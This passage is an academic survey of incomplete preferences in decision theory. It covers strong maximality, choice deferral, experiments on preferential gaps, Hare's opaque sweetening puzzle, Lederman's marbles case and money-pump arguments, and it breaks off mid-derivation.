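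### When an option ties with a rejected one

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that maximality is too permissive for agents whose preferences are not transitive. He imagines a teacher who knows students' abilities only as ranges of marks:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

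The teacher thinks one student is better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so she ranks above him. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse in English, so the teacher counts them as equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked.

If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality permits Ann or Carol. It rules out Bob because Ann is better, even though Bob ties with Carol. Richard Bradley thinks that a rule should permit both of two tied options or neither, and he proposes one called strong maximality. The agent first removes any option if it strictly prefers another on the menu. It then removes anything tied with a removed option, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove. In this case the agent removes Bob and then Carol, which leaves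 only Ann.

Such a rule might remove every option on a menu. Richard Bradley proves that it leaves at least one option on every finite menu exactly when the agent's preferences meet the condition of Suzumura consistency described earlier, which rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this same condition. Complete preferences that are Suzumura consistent are also transitive.

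Maximality and strong maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive, so the difference does not affect the egg and the album. The difference matters only if a rational agent can have ties that break transitivity, and the teacher example does not fully establish that one can. Bob and Carol each win one subject, which looks more like a gap than a tie. If the teacher left them unranked, the preferences would be transitive and both rules would permit Carol.

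### Keeping, deferring and tossing a coin

None of the rules so far determines which of A and B an agent should take. Under Truman Bewley's status quo rule, the agent keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers something else, like the committee with vetoes. Two agents with identical preferences can therefore end up with different things if their starting points differ.

This rule needs a status quo that is itself one of the options. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2016) notes that someone who already has an insurance policy can keep it, while someone without one must either choose a policy or put off the choice and stay uninsured, which may be worse than having any of the policies. For people in the second position, Gerasimou studies a deferral rule under which they choose an optimal option if there is one and otherwise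 choose nothing. The rule fits a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, could not decide between two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

*Choice functions and hard choices* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) defines a hard choice as a menu from which the agent cannot justify choosing any option. A menu can include two options that the agent cannot rank without being hard, since a third option may be better than both. If preferences are transitive and choices meet some consistency conditions, a menu is hard exactly when it contains two maximal options and the agent could not justify choosing either from that pair alone.

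Deferring is an odd choice for a rational agent if it means going without. Schelling preferred either encyclopedia to none, so leaving empty-handed was not a maximal option. Gerasimou accepts that deferring can be worse than taking any of the options, and points to psychological evidence that people defer to avoid regret and self-blame. Deferring makes more sense when the agent can come back later with better information.

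An agent can also choose between two maximal options, A and B, by tossing a coin. If it does not rank A against B and its preferences satisfy independence, it does not rank the toss against simply taking A either, because the toss only replaces half the chance of A with an equal chance of B. A gap between A and B therefore permits the agent to toss a coin but gives it no reason to want to. This complicates experiments that treat randomizing as a sign of a gap.

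### Telling a gap from a tie

Richard Bradley points out that the usual way of inferring preferences from choices cannot detect gaps in an agent's preferences, because it counts two options as tied whenever the agent is willing to take either.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard consistency condition for choices, shares this limitation. It requires that if an agent would choose x from one menu containing y, and y from another menu containing x, then it must also be willing to choose x from the second menu. In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a weaker axiom, under which an agent may reject y from a menu only if it chooses some x from that menu and never chooses y when x is available. On a finite set of options, choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they are the maximal options of some transitive preference relation, complete or not.

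The axiom turns the sweetening test into a test of choices. The table shows which options an agent would be willing to choose:

| Menu | If A and B are tied | If there is a gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A+, A, B | A+ | A+, B |

The pattern for a gap violates the weak axiom, because the agent would choose either A or B from the first menu but, of those two, only B from the second. It satisfies Eliaz and Ok's axiom, because the agent never chooses A when A+ is available.

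Furtado (2015), in a thesis on menu-dependent choice, notes that Eliaz and Ok's axiom cannot account for someone who chooses x over y and x over z but never chooses x when all three are available. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, produces exactly this pattern, with Z in the role of x. An agent that follows the rule can therefore violate the axiom even though its preferences are incomplete.

The test needs a suitable third option, which may not exist. Eliaz and Ok deal with this by restricting the preferences they consider, while Richard Bradley assumes that for every pair there is a sweetened or soured version of one option. A bigger practical obstacle is that the test requires knowing every option the agent would be willing to choose, whereas a person normally takes just one.

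Gerasimou offers another criterion for people who can defer their choice. Two options are tied if, whenever both are available and the person is willing to choose one, she is also willing to choose the other. There is a gap between them if she never chooses either when the other is available. The pattern of deferrals can also help rule out other reasons for deferring. Someone who finds the options unattractive refuses each even when it is offered alone, and someone overwhelmed by long menus has no trouble choosing from short ones.

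Answers that change with the method of asking are weaker evidence of incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues that compare two ways of eliciting the same preference. In one, people choose between two options that differ on two criteria. In the other, they see both values for one option but only one value for the other, and fill in the missing value that would make the options equally good. The two procedures give systematically different results, and so do different descriptions of the same options. A person with no settled preference might well respond like this, but so might a person with a complete ranking who pays more attention to whichever criterion the question makes prominent.

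### Why real choices are hard to test

Researchers who study existing data cannot pick the menus people chose from. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that checking whether the choices in such data could come from maximizing some incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

Suppose someone would choose any of ten options from a menu but rejects an eleventh, y. If her preferences are complete, she prefers all ten to y, but if they may be incomplete, her choice shows only that she prefers at least one of the ten to y, not which one. Every rejected option on every menu adds another such list of possibilities, and an analyst has to pick one from each list without creating a contradiction.

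With infinitely many options, it may take infinitely many observations to show that a person's choices do not come from maximizing one preference. Suppose a person rejects y from a menu that also contains x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, yet is willing to choose y from every pair that contains y and one of the others. These choices cannot all come from maximizing one preference, because the pairs show that nothing on the long menu is better than y. But after any finite number of pairs, y could still be worse than an option the observer has not tested. If the observer assumes complete preferences, two observations are enough, since a person who rejects y in favour of x₁ on one menu should not choose y over x₁ on another.

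When the data contain only one choice per menu, the incomplete model can become impossible to refute, because a person who cannot compare any two options could pick anything from any menu. Cajueiro and Ribeiro provide tools for data that reveal only some of the options a person would choose, and use them to compare the complete and incomplete models in three existing experiments. The incomplete model includes the complete one as a special case, so it always fits at least as many people. A better fit is therefore evidence of incomplete preferences only if it exceeds what the model's extra flexibility alone would produce.

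### Handing the choice to a random device

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can design the menus. In the main experiment of *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), each participant made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls and won €15 if a ball of her chosen colour came up. One urn had a known mix that changed by five balls from each choice to the next, so the chance of winning from that urn fell from 100 percent to zero. The other urn had a fixed mix that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew. Participants could pick either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device decided.

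The design can detect gaps in preference even though the label mentions indifference, because each change of five balls makes the known urn better or worse. A person who thinks the unknown urn has a 40 percent chance of paying out is indifferent only when the known urn also offers 40 percent, so she should choose the middle option at most once. A person who thinks the chance is somewhere between 33 and 47 percent might choose it at 35, 40 and 45 percent.

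Of the 35 participants in the analysis, 23 percent never used the middle option, 29 percent used it once and 48 percent used it at least twice. Most of those who used it more than once did so in consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl excluded another 20 participants for making clearly inferior choices at the ends of the list, such as turning down a guaranteed €15, but report similar results with everyone included.

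Two further experiments tested other explanations. One tested whether people use the middle option whenever two prospects seem nearly equal, by asking them to compare a known urn with a sure €7.50. Of the 40 participants analysed, 90 percent used the middle option at most once, which counts against that explanation. In the other experiment, Cettolin and Riedl raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. If people had a range of beliefs about that urn, they should then have been unable to rank it against known urns with higher chances of winning. The middle option did become more common when the known urn's chance of winning was 55 or 60 percent. People also used it slightly more often overall, 2.6 times on average instead of 2.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

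Cettolin and Riedl also considered whether people treat neighbouring probabilities as almost the same, as psychological theories of risk allow. They used a separate set of lottery choices to estimate how strongly each participant did this. Only 3 of the 17 repeated users distorted probabilities enough to explain their choices.

A taste for randomizing is harder to exclude. Some people may like having a coin decide, or may see a mixture of a known and an unknown urn as a hedge. They can have complete preferences and still strictly prefer the middle option in several rows. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore added a task to separate the two explanations. Among the people with this pattern, who again made up about half of the participants, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, a third behaved as a taste for randomizing predicts, and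 the rest fitted both explanations. If these shares hold more widely, the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants points to incomplete preferences rather than a taste for randomizing.

The two explanations may also apply to the same people. *Difficult Decisions* reports an experiment whose payment scheme puts bounds on the choices that even very general models of complete preferences can explain. Choices that did not fit standard expected utility usually fell outside those bounds too, and people whose behaviour suggested gaps in their preferences also tended to randomize deliberately.

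### Letting people say they do not know

Asking people whether they can rank two options is more direct, but they need a reason to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to infer which gambles they liked, then pick one for them in a question they had not faced. A randomly selected tenth of participants received a bonus. The algorithm did not use the answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2", so participants had a reason to give it when a guess might distort the algorithm's pick.

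The gambles paid different sums depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. Each of the 639 participants in the main sample compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones. They could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say they did not know. In a separate part of the experiment, they faced the same 50 comparisons and had to choose.

In the free part, 39 percent of participants said at least once that they did not know, but such answers made up only about 3 percent of all comparisons and about 7 percent of those participants' comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced-choice experiments probably measure tastes fairly well when the gambles are this simple.

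Participants seem to have distinguished gaps from ties. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. "Don't know" answers also tended to involve pairs whose payoffs were further apart than those of tied pairs. These answers mostly fit the theory, which predicts that someone who cannot rank a gamble against the fixed one will not prefer the fixed one to a third gamble that pays more than the first in every case. When participants expressed a strict preference between such an improved gamble and the fixed one, they preferred the improved gamble 87 percent of the time. When the gamble was worsened instead, they preferred the fixed one 78 percent of the time.

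In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as awkward formulas, and 76 percent of people said at least once that they did not know which option they preferred. This shows that people will say they don't know when they have reason to. But it is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences, since someone who cannot work out what a gamble pays may simply lack information.

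The two sets of experiments suggest different sources for the gaps. Cettolin and Riedl found repeated use of the random device only when probabilities were unknown, which points to unsettled beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps in 43 percent of people who were unsure how likely a verb was and in 36 percent of those who were sure. When they gave new participants exact probabilities, 37 percent still reported a gap. They conclude that unsettled attitudes to risk matter more than unsettled beliefs. Part of the difference may arise because Nielsen and Rigotti count a person as having a gap after a single "don't know" in 50 comparisons, whereas Cettolin and Riedl look for a range of prospects that a person cannot rank.

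Estimates of how many people have gaps vary just as much with the method. The table adds results from earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review:

| What researchers counted as a sign of a gap | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Saying "I do not know", after which the experimenter chose | about 10% |
| Paying a small cost to put off choosing between headsets | 35% |
| Saying at least once that one cannot rank two gambles | 39% |
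| Letting a random device choose between urns at least twice | 48% |
| Randomizing over a range of comparisons | 50–75% |
| Marking at least one comparison as "not sure" | 87% |

### Noise, inattention and ties

Nielsen and Rigotti also give a much higher figure. Participants reversed 14 percent of their stated strict preferences between the free and forced parts. If each reversal is a sign of a gap that the person did not notice or report, 98 percent of participants have incomplete preferences.

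This figure means little by itself. Each participant stated around 45 strict preferences, so if everyone reversed 14 percent of them at random, fewer than one person in 500 would have no reversals. Inattention probably accounts for some of the reversals. When one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants ranked it higher only 89 percent of the time, and the other 11 percent can hardly be due to gaps in their preferences.

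A better argument for hidden gaps is that reversals were most common in the comparisons that other participants said they could not rank. The correlation was about 0.8 for both fixed gambles. But people with complete preferences but noisy choices would also reverse most often when two gambles are close in value, and those may be the comparisons that others find hard. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data cannot separate noisy choice from hidden gaps.

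Forced choices were also less consistent. Transitivity failed in 4.0 percent of them, compared with 1.7 percent of strict preferences in the free part, or 3.3 percent once ties are counted. About 29 percent of the failures under forced choice involved a pair that the person had called tied or unrankable when free to do so, only modestly more than the 22 percent among transitive choices. Ties and unrankable pairs therefore explain some of the inconsistency but not most of it.

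Ties can also produce reversals, since an indifferent person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, examine this explanation by showing people the same menus repeatedly without feedback. People may also settle their preferences as they repeat the choices, in which case early choices would be a poor guide to later ones.

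### Familiar anomalies without loss aversion

If people's preferences do have gaps, some well-known oddities of choice may be rational. *Choices without preferences*, the psychology paper that rejects completeness as a standard of rationality, divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how a person evaluates options, and "implementation theory", which covers the policies a person uses to act on preferences that leave some choices open. One conservative policy is to favour what the person already has or is doing. Another policy is to choose arbitrarily and then keep later choices consistent with the first.

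The endowment effect is the finding that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone cannot rank a mug against any sum between $4 and $8. If she trades only when she strictly prefers what she would get, she will not sell the mug for less than $8 or buy it for more than $4. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. *Choices without preferences* argues that acting on incomplete preferences in this conservative way explains the effect better. The same policy accounts for people's tendency to stay with the status quo.

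Incomplete preferences can also make someone appear to commit the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose she starts one of two projects that she cannot rank, and the other then becomes slightly more attractive. She may still be unable to rank them, so she continues with the first. An observer who assumes she was indifferent at the start will think she is continuing only because of the money she has already spent.

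The policy of consistent arbitrary choice explains what psychologists call coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number can influence the price a person first puts on an unfamiliar good, but her later prices for larger or smaller amounts of it follow sensibly from the first. Someone who cannot rank the good against a range of prices has to pick some price in that range. Keeping her later prices in line with that one then prevents her from paying more for less.

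If people know exactly what an object is worth to them, the gap account predicts that their buying and selling prices will be the same, because there is no sum they cannot rank against the object. Loss aversion predicts that the two prices will still differ, because losses weigh more than gains.

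## Risky options whose outcomes cannot be ranked

An agent's utility functions can all rank two gambles the same way even though they rank the prizes differently. The philosopher Caspar Hare built a puzzle on this fact in *Take the sugar* (2010). Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg (A) and which gets the album (B), then puts a dollar in the right-hand box while the agent watches. The agent may keep one box. It cannot rank the egg against the album, even if a dollar is added to either.

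| | Egg on the right | Album on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | A+ | B+ |
| Left-hand box | B | A |

The question is whether the agent must take the box with the dollar or may take either.

### How the two answers arise

Suppose the agent has two utility functions. The first assigns 10 to the egg and 0 to the album, the second assigns 0 to the egg and 10 to the album, and the dollar adds 1 under both. The right-hand box then has an expected utility of 6 under each function, and the left-hand box has 5. Ryan Doody gives the general proof in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019). Every utility function consistent with the agent's preferences assigns a higher value to A+ than to A and to B+ than to B, so half of u(A+) plus half of u(B+) exceeds half of u(A) plus half of u(B), however the function ranks the egg against the album. On the multi-utility approach, the agent therefore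 strictly prefers the right-hand box.

Now suppose the agent could look inside. It would be choosing between A+ and B if the egg is on the right, and between B+ and A if the album is on the right. It has no preference in either case. So it knows before looking that it would not prefer the right-hand box, whatever it found.

Hare developed a theory for each answer and cautiously favoured the first. Prospectism permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion of the agent's preferences. This is close to Levi's E-admissibility, and it requires the agent to take the dollar. Deferentialism lets the agent use a different completion in each state, once all the completions are on a common scale. The agent can use the second function when the album is on the left and the first when the egg is on the left. The left-hand box then scores 10 in both states and the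 right-hand box scores 1, so the agent may leave the dollar.

### The case for taking the dollar

A third box could hold A+ whenever the left-hand box holds A, and B+ whenever the left-hand box holds B. The agent would prefer this box to the left-hand one however the coin fell. But the third box offers an even chance of A+ or B+, as the right-hand box does. If only the prizes and their probabilities matter, the agent must also prefer the right-hand box to the left-hand one.

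The principle behind this reasoning is stochastic dominance. It ranks one gamble above another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. It is among the least disputed principles for complete preferences, and Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that it should also govern incomplete ones. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with two gambles on a fair coin. One pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Although the second pays more on tails, anyone who likes money should take the first, because it gives equal chances of $4 and $2 while the second gives equal chances of $3 and $1.

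Hare also gave a simpler but weaker argument, that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box and the agent has no reason to take the left. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a charity that tosses a coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each. The recipient wants the casual voucher together with a suit far more than anything else, and only the left-hand box can contain that combination. Yet each box offers the same chances of a suit and of each voucher, so counting reasons separately favours the box with the dollar. The recipient has to evaluate whole outcomes, as prospectism does, and prospectism can recommend the left-hand box here.

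### The case for permitting either box

Schoenfield's *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) offers the best defence of leaving the dollar. A donor must deliver cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, whose values she cannot rank. One is to the east and the other to the west, but she has forgotten which is which. If she drives east, she can also give a traveller a lift. She is certain that going east would not turn out better overall than going west. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, so a theory that requires her to go east has "an expected-value fetish".

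According to a related argument, the agent should defer to its better-informed self, which would have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson show that such deference fails in general. Suppose one gamble yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields the reverse. An agent that does not know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though it would not be if it knew. Anyone who defends deference must therefore explain why an agent may defer when it foresees having no preference, but should not when it foresees not being indifferent.

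Schoenfield's argument does not depend on deference, and Francis and Gustafsson answer it separately. In their reply, careers as a lawyer and a poet replace the egg and the album. Choosing the sweetened gamble gains as much fulfilment if the coin lands one way as it loses if it lands the other. The same is true of salary, except that the agent also gets an extra dollar. So everything the agent cares about in the outcomes is either balanced or favours the sweetened gamble. On this view, it is Schoenfield's principle that is fetishistic, because following it means caring about whether one outcome is better overall and ignoring the considerations that make outcomes better. This seems right to me about what the agent values, but it assumes that gains in one state can offset losses in another, which a deferentialist may deny.

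Their own argument for the dollar starts from a case without gaps. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to poison and an orange to poison, but cannot rank the fruits. It should not care which side of a fair coin brings the apple and which the poison, and likewise for the orange. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
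| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by a swap of poison with one fruit, so the agent is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. Those two differ only in which of the first two states gives the apple and which the orange, so the agent must also be indifferent to swapping the fruits. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent to swapping the contents of the left-hand box between heads and tails. The right-hand box is better than this swapped version in both states.

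The argument uses the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles ignores the states where they give the same outcome. This principle is closely related to independence, so a deferentialist can reject it. The only other ways to resist the argument are to give up transitivity or to care which side of the coin brings the apple and which brings the poison, and neither is attractive.

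### What Competitiveness permits

Bales and colleagues propose a test for a decision theory rather than a full theory. An option is competitive if in every state its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, and their principle, Competitiveness, makes every competitive option permissible. They apply it only where the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states.

Both of Hare's boxes are competitive, so the principle permits either. It is compatible with deferentialism, but it rules out prospectism and any other theory that requires an option whenever all the agent's utility functions favour it. The principle never forbids an option by itself, and it has no implications when no option is competitive.

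Hare compared the two boxes with a single closed box that holds either the egg or the album, which the agent can take with or without a dollar. The agent should clearly take the dollar, and the prizes and probabilities match those of the two-box case. Bales and colleagues reply that the agent should take the dollar here because it improves the outcome in every state, which would still be true if a die roll made the egg much less likely than the album. With two boxes and such a die, prospectism permits either box. They conclude that prospectism requires taking the box with the dollar only when the chances are exactly equal.

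That conclusion is too strong. With the two functions above, prospectism requires the agent to choose the right-hand box whenever the chance that it holds the egg is between 45 and 55 percent. The range shrinks to a single point only if, across the agent's functions, the difference between the egg and the album can be worth any number of dollars. Outside the range, the left-hand box offers a better chance of the item that one of the functions favours, which is a good reason to permit choosing it.

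Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible: if some options are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. A case from Francis and Gustafsson counts against it:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B | A |
| Second gamble | A | A+ | B |
| Third gamble | B | A | A+ |

In a choice between the first two, only the first is competitive, because it is better in state 1 and unranked elsewhere. Likewise, only the second is competitive against the third, and only the third against the first. The stronger principle therefore requires circular choices among gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes. Competitiveness itself avoids this, but it loses some support, since its appeal came partly from resembling ordinary dominance. Doody adds that the resemblance is weak, because two options are equally good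 if each is at least as good as the other in every state, but not necessarily if each is only no worse than the other.

### Putting the completions to a vote

Prospectism permits both A+ and B when the agent chooses among A+, A and B for certain. Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, narrows this to one option by letting the completions vote. Three strict rankings respect the preference for A+ over A, and each gives two points to its first option and one to its second:

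| Option | Points from "A+ over B over A" | Points from "B over A+ over A" | Points from "A+ over A over B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent must choose A+. Kaivanto aims to block sequences of swaps that are each permitted but together end in a loss. He allows other voting rules, as long as the agent sticks to one and never breaks ties at random.

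The vote replaces the gap with a complete ranking that depends on which options are on the list. B beats A here only because the list includes A+. If the list contained B+ instead of A+, A would beat B, and if it contained both, A and B would tie. Kaivanto also argues that the method gives better than even odds of picking the option with the higher utility. This makes sense if the agent has a hidden complete ranking, but not if the preferences really are incomplete. Kaivanto applies the method only to sure options. If it were extended to Hare's boxes, it would choose the box with the dollar, since every completion ranks that box first.

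### Lederman's puzzle

Accepting stochastic dominance settles Hare's case but not a second puzzle, which Lederman poses in *Of marbles and matchsticks* for preferences that respond to several dimensions. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional item of either kind as much as the last and is neutral about risk, but she can't always trade one kind off against the other. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman offers her the Hard Game, in which a fair coin toss decides which of these trades she makes.

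Three principles conflict over whether she must prefer the game to what she has:

- Unidimensional Expectations: if a game's prizes differ only in matchsticks, or only in marbles, she is indifferent between the game and its average prize.
- Independence, as before.
- Negative Dominance: she prefers one game to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

The first two principles require her to prefer the Hard Game, and the third forbids it. The derivation uses a four-sided die, with each prize written as a change in matchsticks followed by a change in marbles:

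| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. Rolls 1 and 2 of the original game form an even gamble on matchsticks alone, which averages to no change. Rolls 3 and 4 do the same for marbles. By Independence, Mira is indifferent between the original game and what she has.
2. The improved game adds four marbles on roll 2 and four matchsticks on roll 4, so she prefers it to what she has.
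3. Rolls 2 and 3 of the improved game both bring four marbles, and their average is (−2, 4). Rolls 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2).
4. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved game and a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). That toss is the Hard Game, so she must prefer it to what she has.

Stochastic dominance does not decide the matter, because no swapping of heads and tails makes the game's prizes better than what Mira has.

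### What each way out costs

Unidimensional Expectations is the hardest principle to give up, since it nearly restates what it means to value each item steadily and be neutral about risk. It also raises a problem for those who permit taking either of Hare's boxes. Suppose one coin toss loses Mira four matchsticks on heads and wins her four on tails, while another loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four on tails. The second gains her one marble on average and the first gains her nothing, so she should prefer the second. But she has no preference between the two outcomes on heads or between the two on tails, so Competitiveness permits the first. Deferentialism has a worse problem, because it lets her refuse a toss that wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails, on the grounds that she may count matchsticks as nearly worthless on heads and valuable on tails.

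Someone who gives up Negative Dominance must explain why Mira should want a game when she wants none of its prizes. Suppose a game has a 60 percent chance of paying nothing, a 20 percent chance of (9, −3) and a 20 percent chance of (−3, 9). It averages 1.2 of each item, so Independence requires her to prefer it to a sure marble and matchstick, even though its outcome is never better than that pair and is probably worse. To those who regard gaps in preference as vagueness, Lederman suggests that it may be definite that the game is better for Mira but indefinite which of its prizes is better.

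Another explanation does not rely on vagueness. On every weighting of matchsticks against marbles, at least one prize of the Hard Game is better than what Mira has, and by more than the other is worse, if the other is worse at all. So under Levi's rule, she may not keep what she has when both trades are available. Lederman finds this implausible, because under the same rule she may keep it when only one trade is available. But the urn example in the previous section gave a reason to accept this pattern.

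Francis and Gustafsson use a job offer to make giving up Negative Dominance seem natural. One package pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every extra dollar equally, and every extra day of holiday equally, could sensibly prefer the first package to the toss without preferring it to either of the toss's possible outcomes.

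Giving up Independence is a workable alternative. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman's formal companion paper, constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance, stochastic dominance and a stronger version of Unidimensional Expectations. Under that version, a game is worth its average whenever the agent can rank all its prizes against one another. The problem appears at step 4, where Mira is indifferent between each half of the improved game and its average, yet not between the whole game and a toss between those averages. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because she has none. This seems harder to justify than wanting the Hard Game, which the weightings at least explain.

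### Independence and sets of utility functions

The two puzzles separate positions that Hare's boxes alone would group together:

| Position | Must the agent take the dollar? | Must Mira prefer the Hard Game? | Does Independence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of utility functions, prospectism | yes | yes | yes |
| Lederman's theory with Negative Dominance | yes | no | no |
| Deferentialism | no | no | no |

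Taking the dollar therefore does not commit an agent to the multi-utility approach. But the theorem behind that approach assumes Independence, so if an agent is risk-neutral, like Mira, and does not prefer the Hard Game, no set of utility functions can represent its preferences.

Another option is to conclude that it is a mistake to allow gaps in the ranking. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) argues for this conclusion about judgments of what is better overall, using an example that needs no quantities. Let a and b be lives as an artist and a banker that cannot be ranked, and let a+ be a slightly better life as an artist than a.

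| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | one person gets a, the other b | the two swap lives |
| Second lottery | both get a+ | both get b |

The second lottery gives each person an even chance of a+ or b instead of a or b, so it seems better for both. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better. The conflict would disappear if all lives and outcomes could be ranked. Tarsney and colleagues still think that those who believe some cannot be ranked should reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it would also rule out deferentialism.

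Lederman regards the marbles puzzle as only modest evidence for completeness. Friendship and achievement make a life better, whereas a gamble offers only a chance of them, so a ranking of gambles may be problematic even if the ranking of lives is not. And if Mira knew that two options were not equally good for her but that neither was better, it is hard to see why she should form a preference between them.

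## Money-pump arguments for complete preferences

An agent with a preferential gap can make two choices, neither of which goes against its preferences, and end up worse off by its own standards. This can happen with just a few options whose outcomes are certain and a sequence of offers that the agent knows about in advance. Defenders of completeness treat such losses as evidence that gaps are irrational. But the agent could also have avoided the loss without going against its preferences, which is a problem for their argument.

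### Two decision trees

Let A be the egg and B the album, as before, and let A− be the egg minus a dollar. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the three.

In the single-souring tree, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent can take A now, or move on and choose between B and A−. Its preferences permit moving on, since that may lead to B, which it does not rank below A. They then permit taking either B or A−, because it does not rank them. But an agent that moves on and takes A− ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A at the start.

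In the single-sweetening tree, the agent can take A now, or move on and choose between B and A+. An agent that expects to pick B later has no preference between stopping and moving on, so it may stop too early and take A when it could have had A+.

| Tree | Plan | Is there a plan the agent strictly prefers? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | take A | no |
| Single-souring | move on, take B | no |
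| Single-souring | move on, take A− | yes, taking A |
| Single-sweetening | take A | yes, moving on and taking A+ |
| Single-sweetening | move on, take B | no |
| Single-sweetening | move on, take A+ | no |

An agent with transitive preferences that was indifferent between the egg and the album would avoid both losses. It would prefer B to A−, so it would take B at the end of the first tree. It would prefer A+ to B, so it would move on in the second tree and take A+.

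### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step towards the loss, and non-forcing if they only permit it. The standard forcing pumps target cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and would still prefer X to Y after paying a small sum for it. Call X with that payment X−. In the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent faces up to three choices:

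1. Take X−, or move on.
2. Take Y, or move on.
3. Take Z or X.

The agent can work backwards. At the third choice it would take Z, so at the second it would take Y rather than move on and get Z. At the first choice it therefore takes X− rather than move on and get Y. It has paid for X, which it could have kept for free by declining the first two offers and choosing X at the third choice.

Nothing comparable happens in the single-souring tree. An exploiter who offers those trades might end up swapping an album for an egg and gaining nothing. Gustafsson accepts that non-forcing pumps make poor exploitation schemes. He also notes that gaps do no harm unless they persist when one option is made slightly worse. Relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's ties as gaps would make it no easier to exploit.

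### From a possible loss to a required one

Gustafsson does not rest the case for completeness on the single-souring tree alone. He uses it to derive a rule of caution, and then builds a forcing pump against agents that follow the rule. The derivation goes as follows:

1. It is irrational to move on and then take A−, because the agent knew it could have had A for free.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its sequence of choices is not, at least one of the choices is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
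3. Whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. This is Decision-Tree Separability. By the second choice, A is out of reach and the agent has no preference between B and A−, so taking A− is not irrational.
4. The irrational choice must therefore have been moving on.
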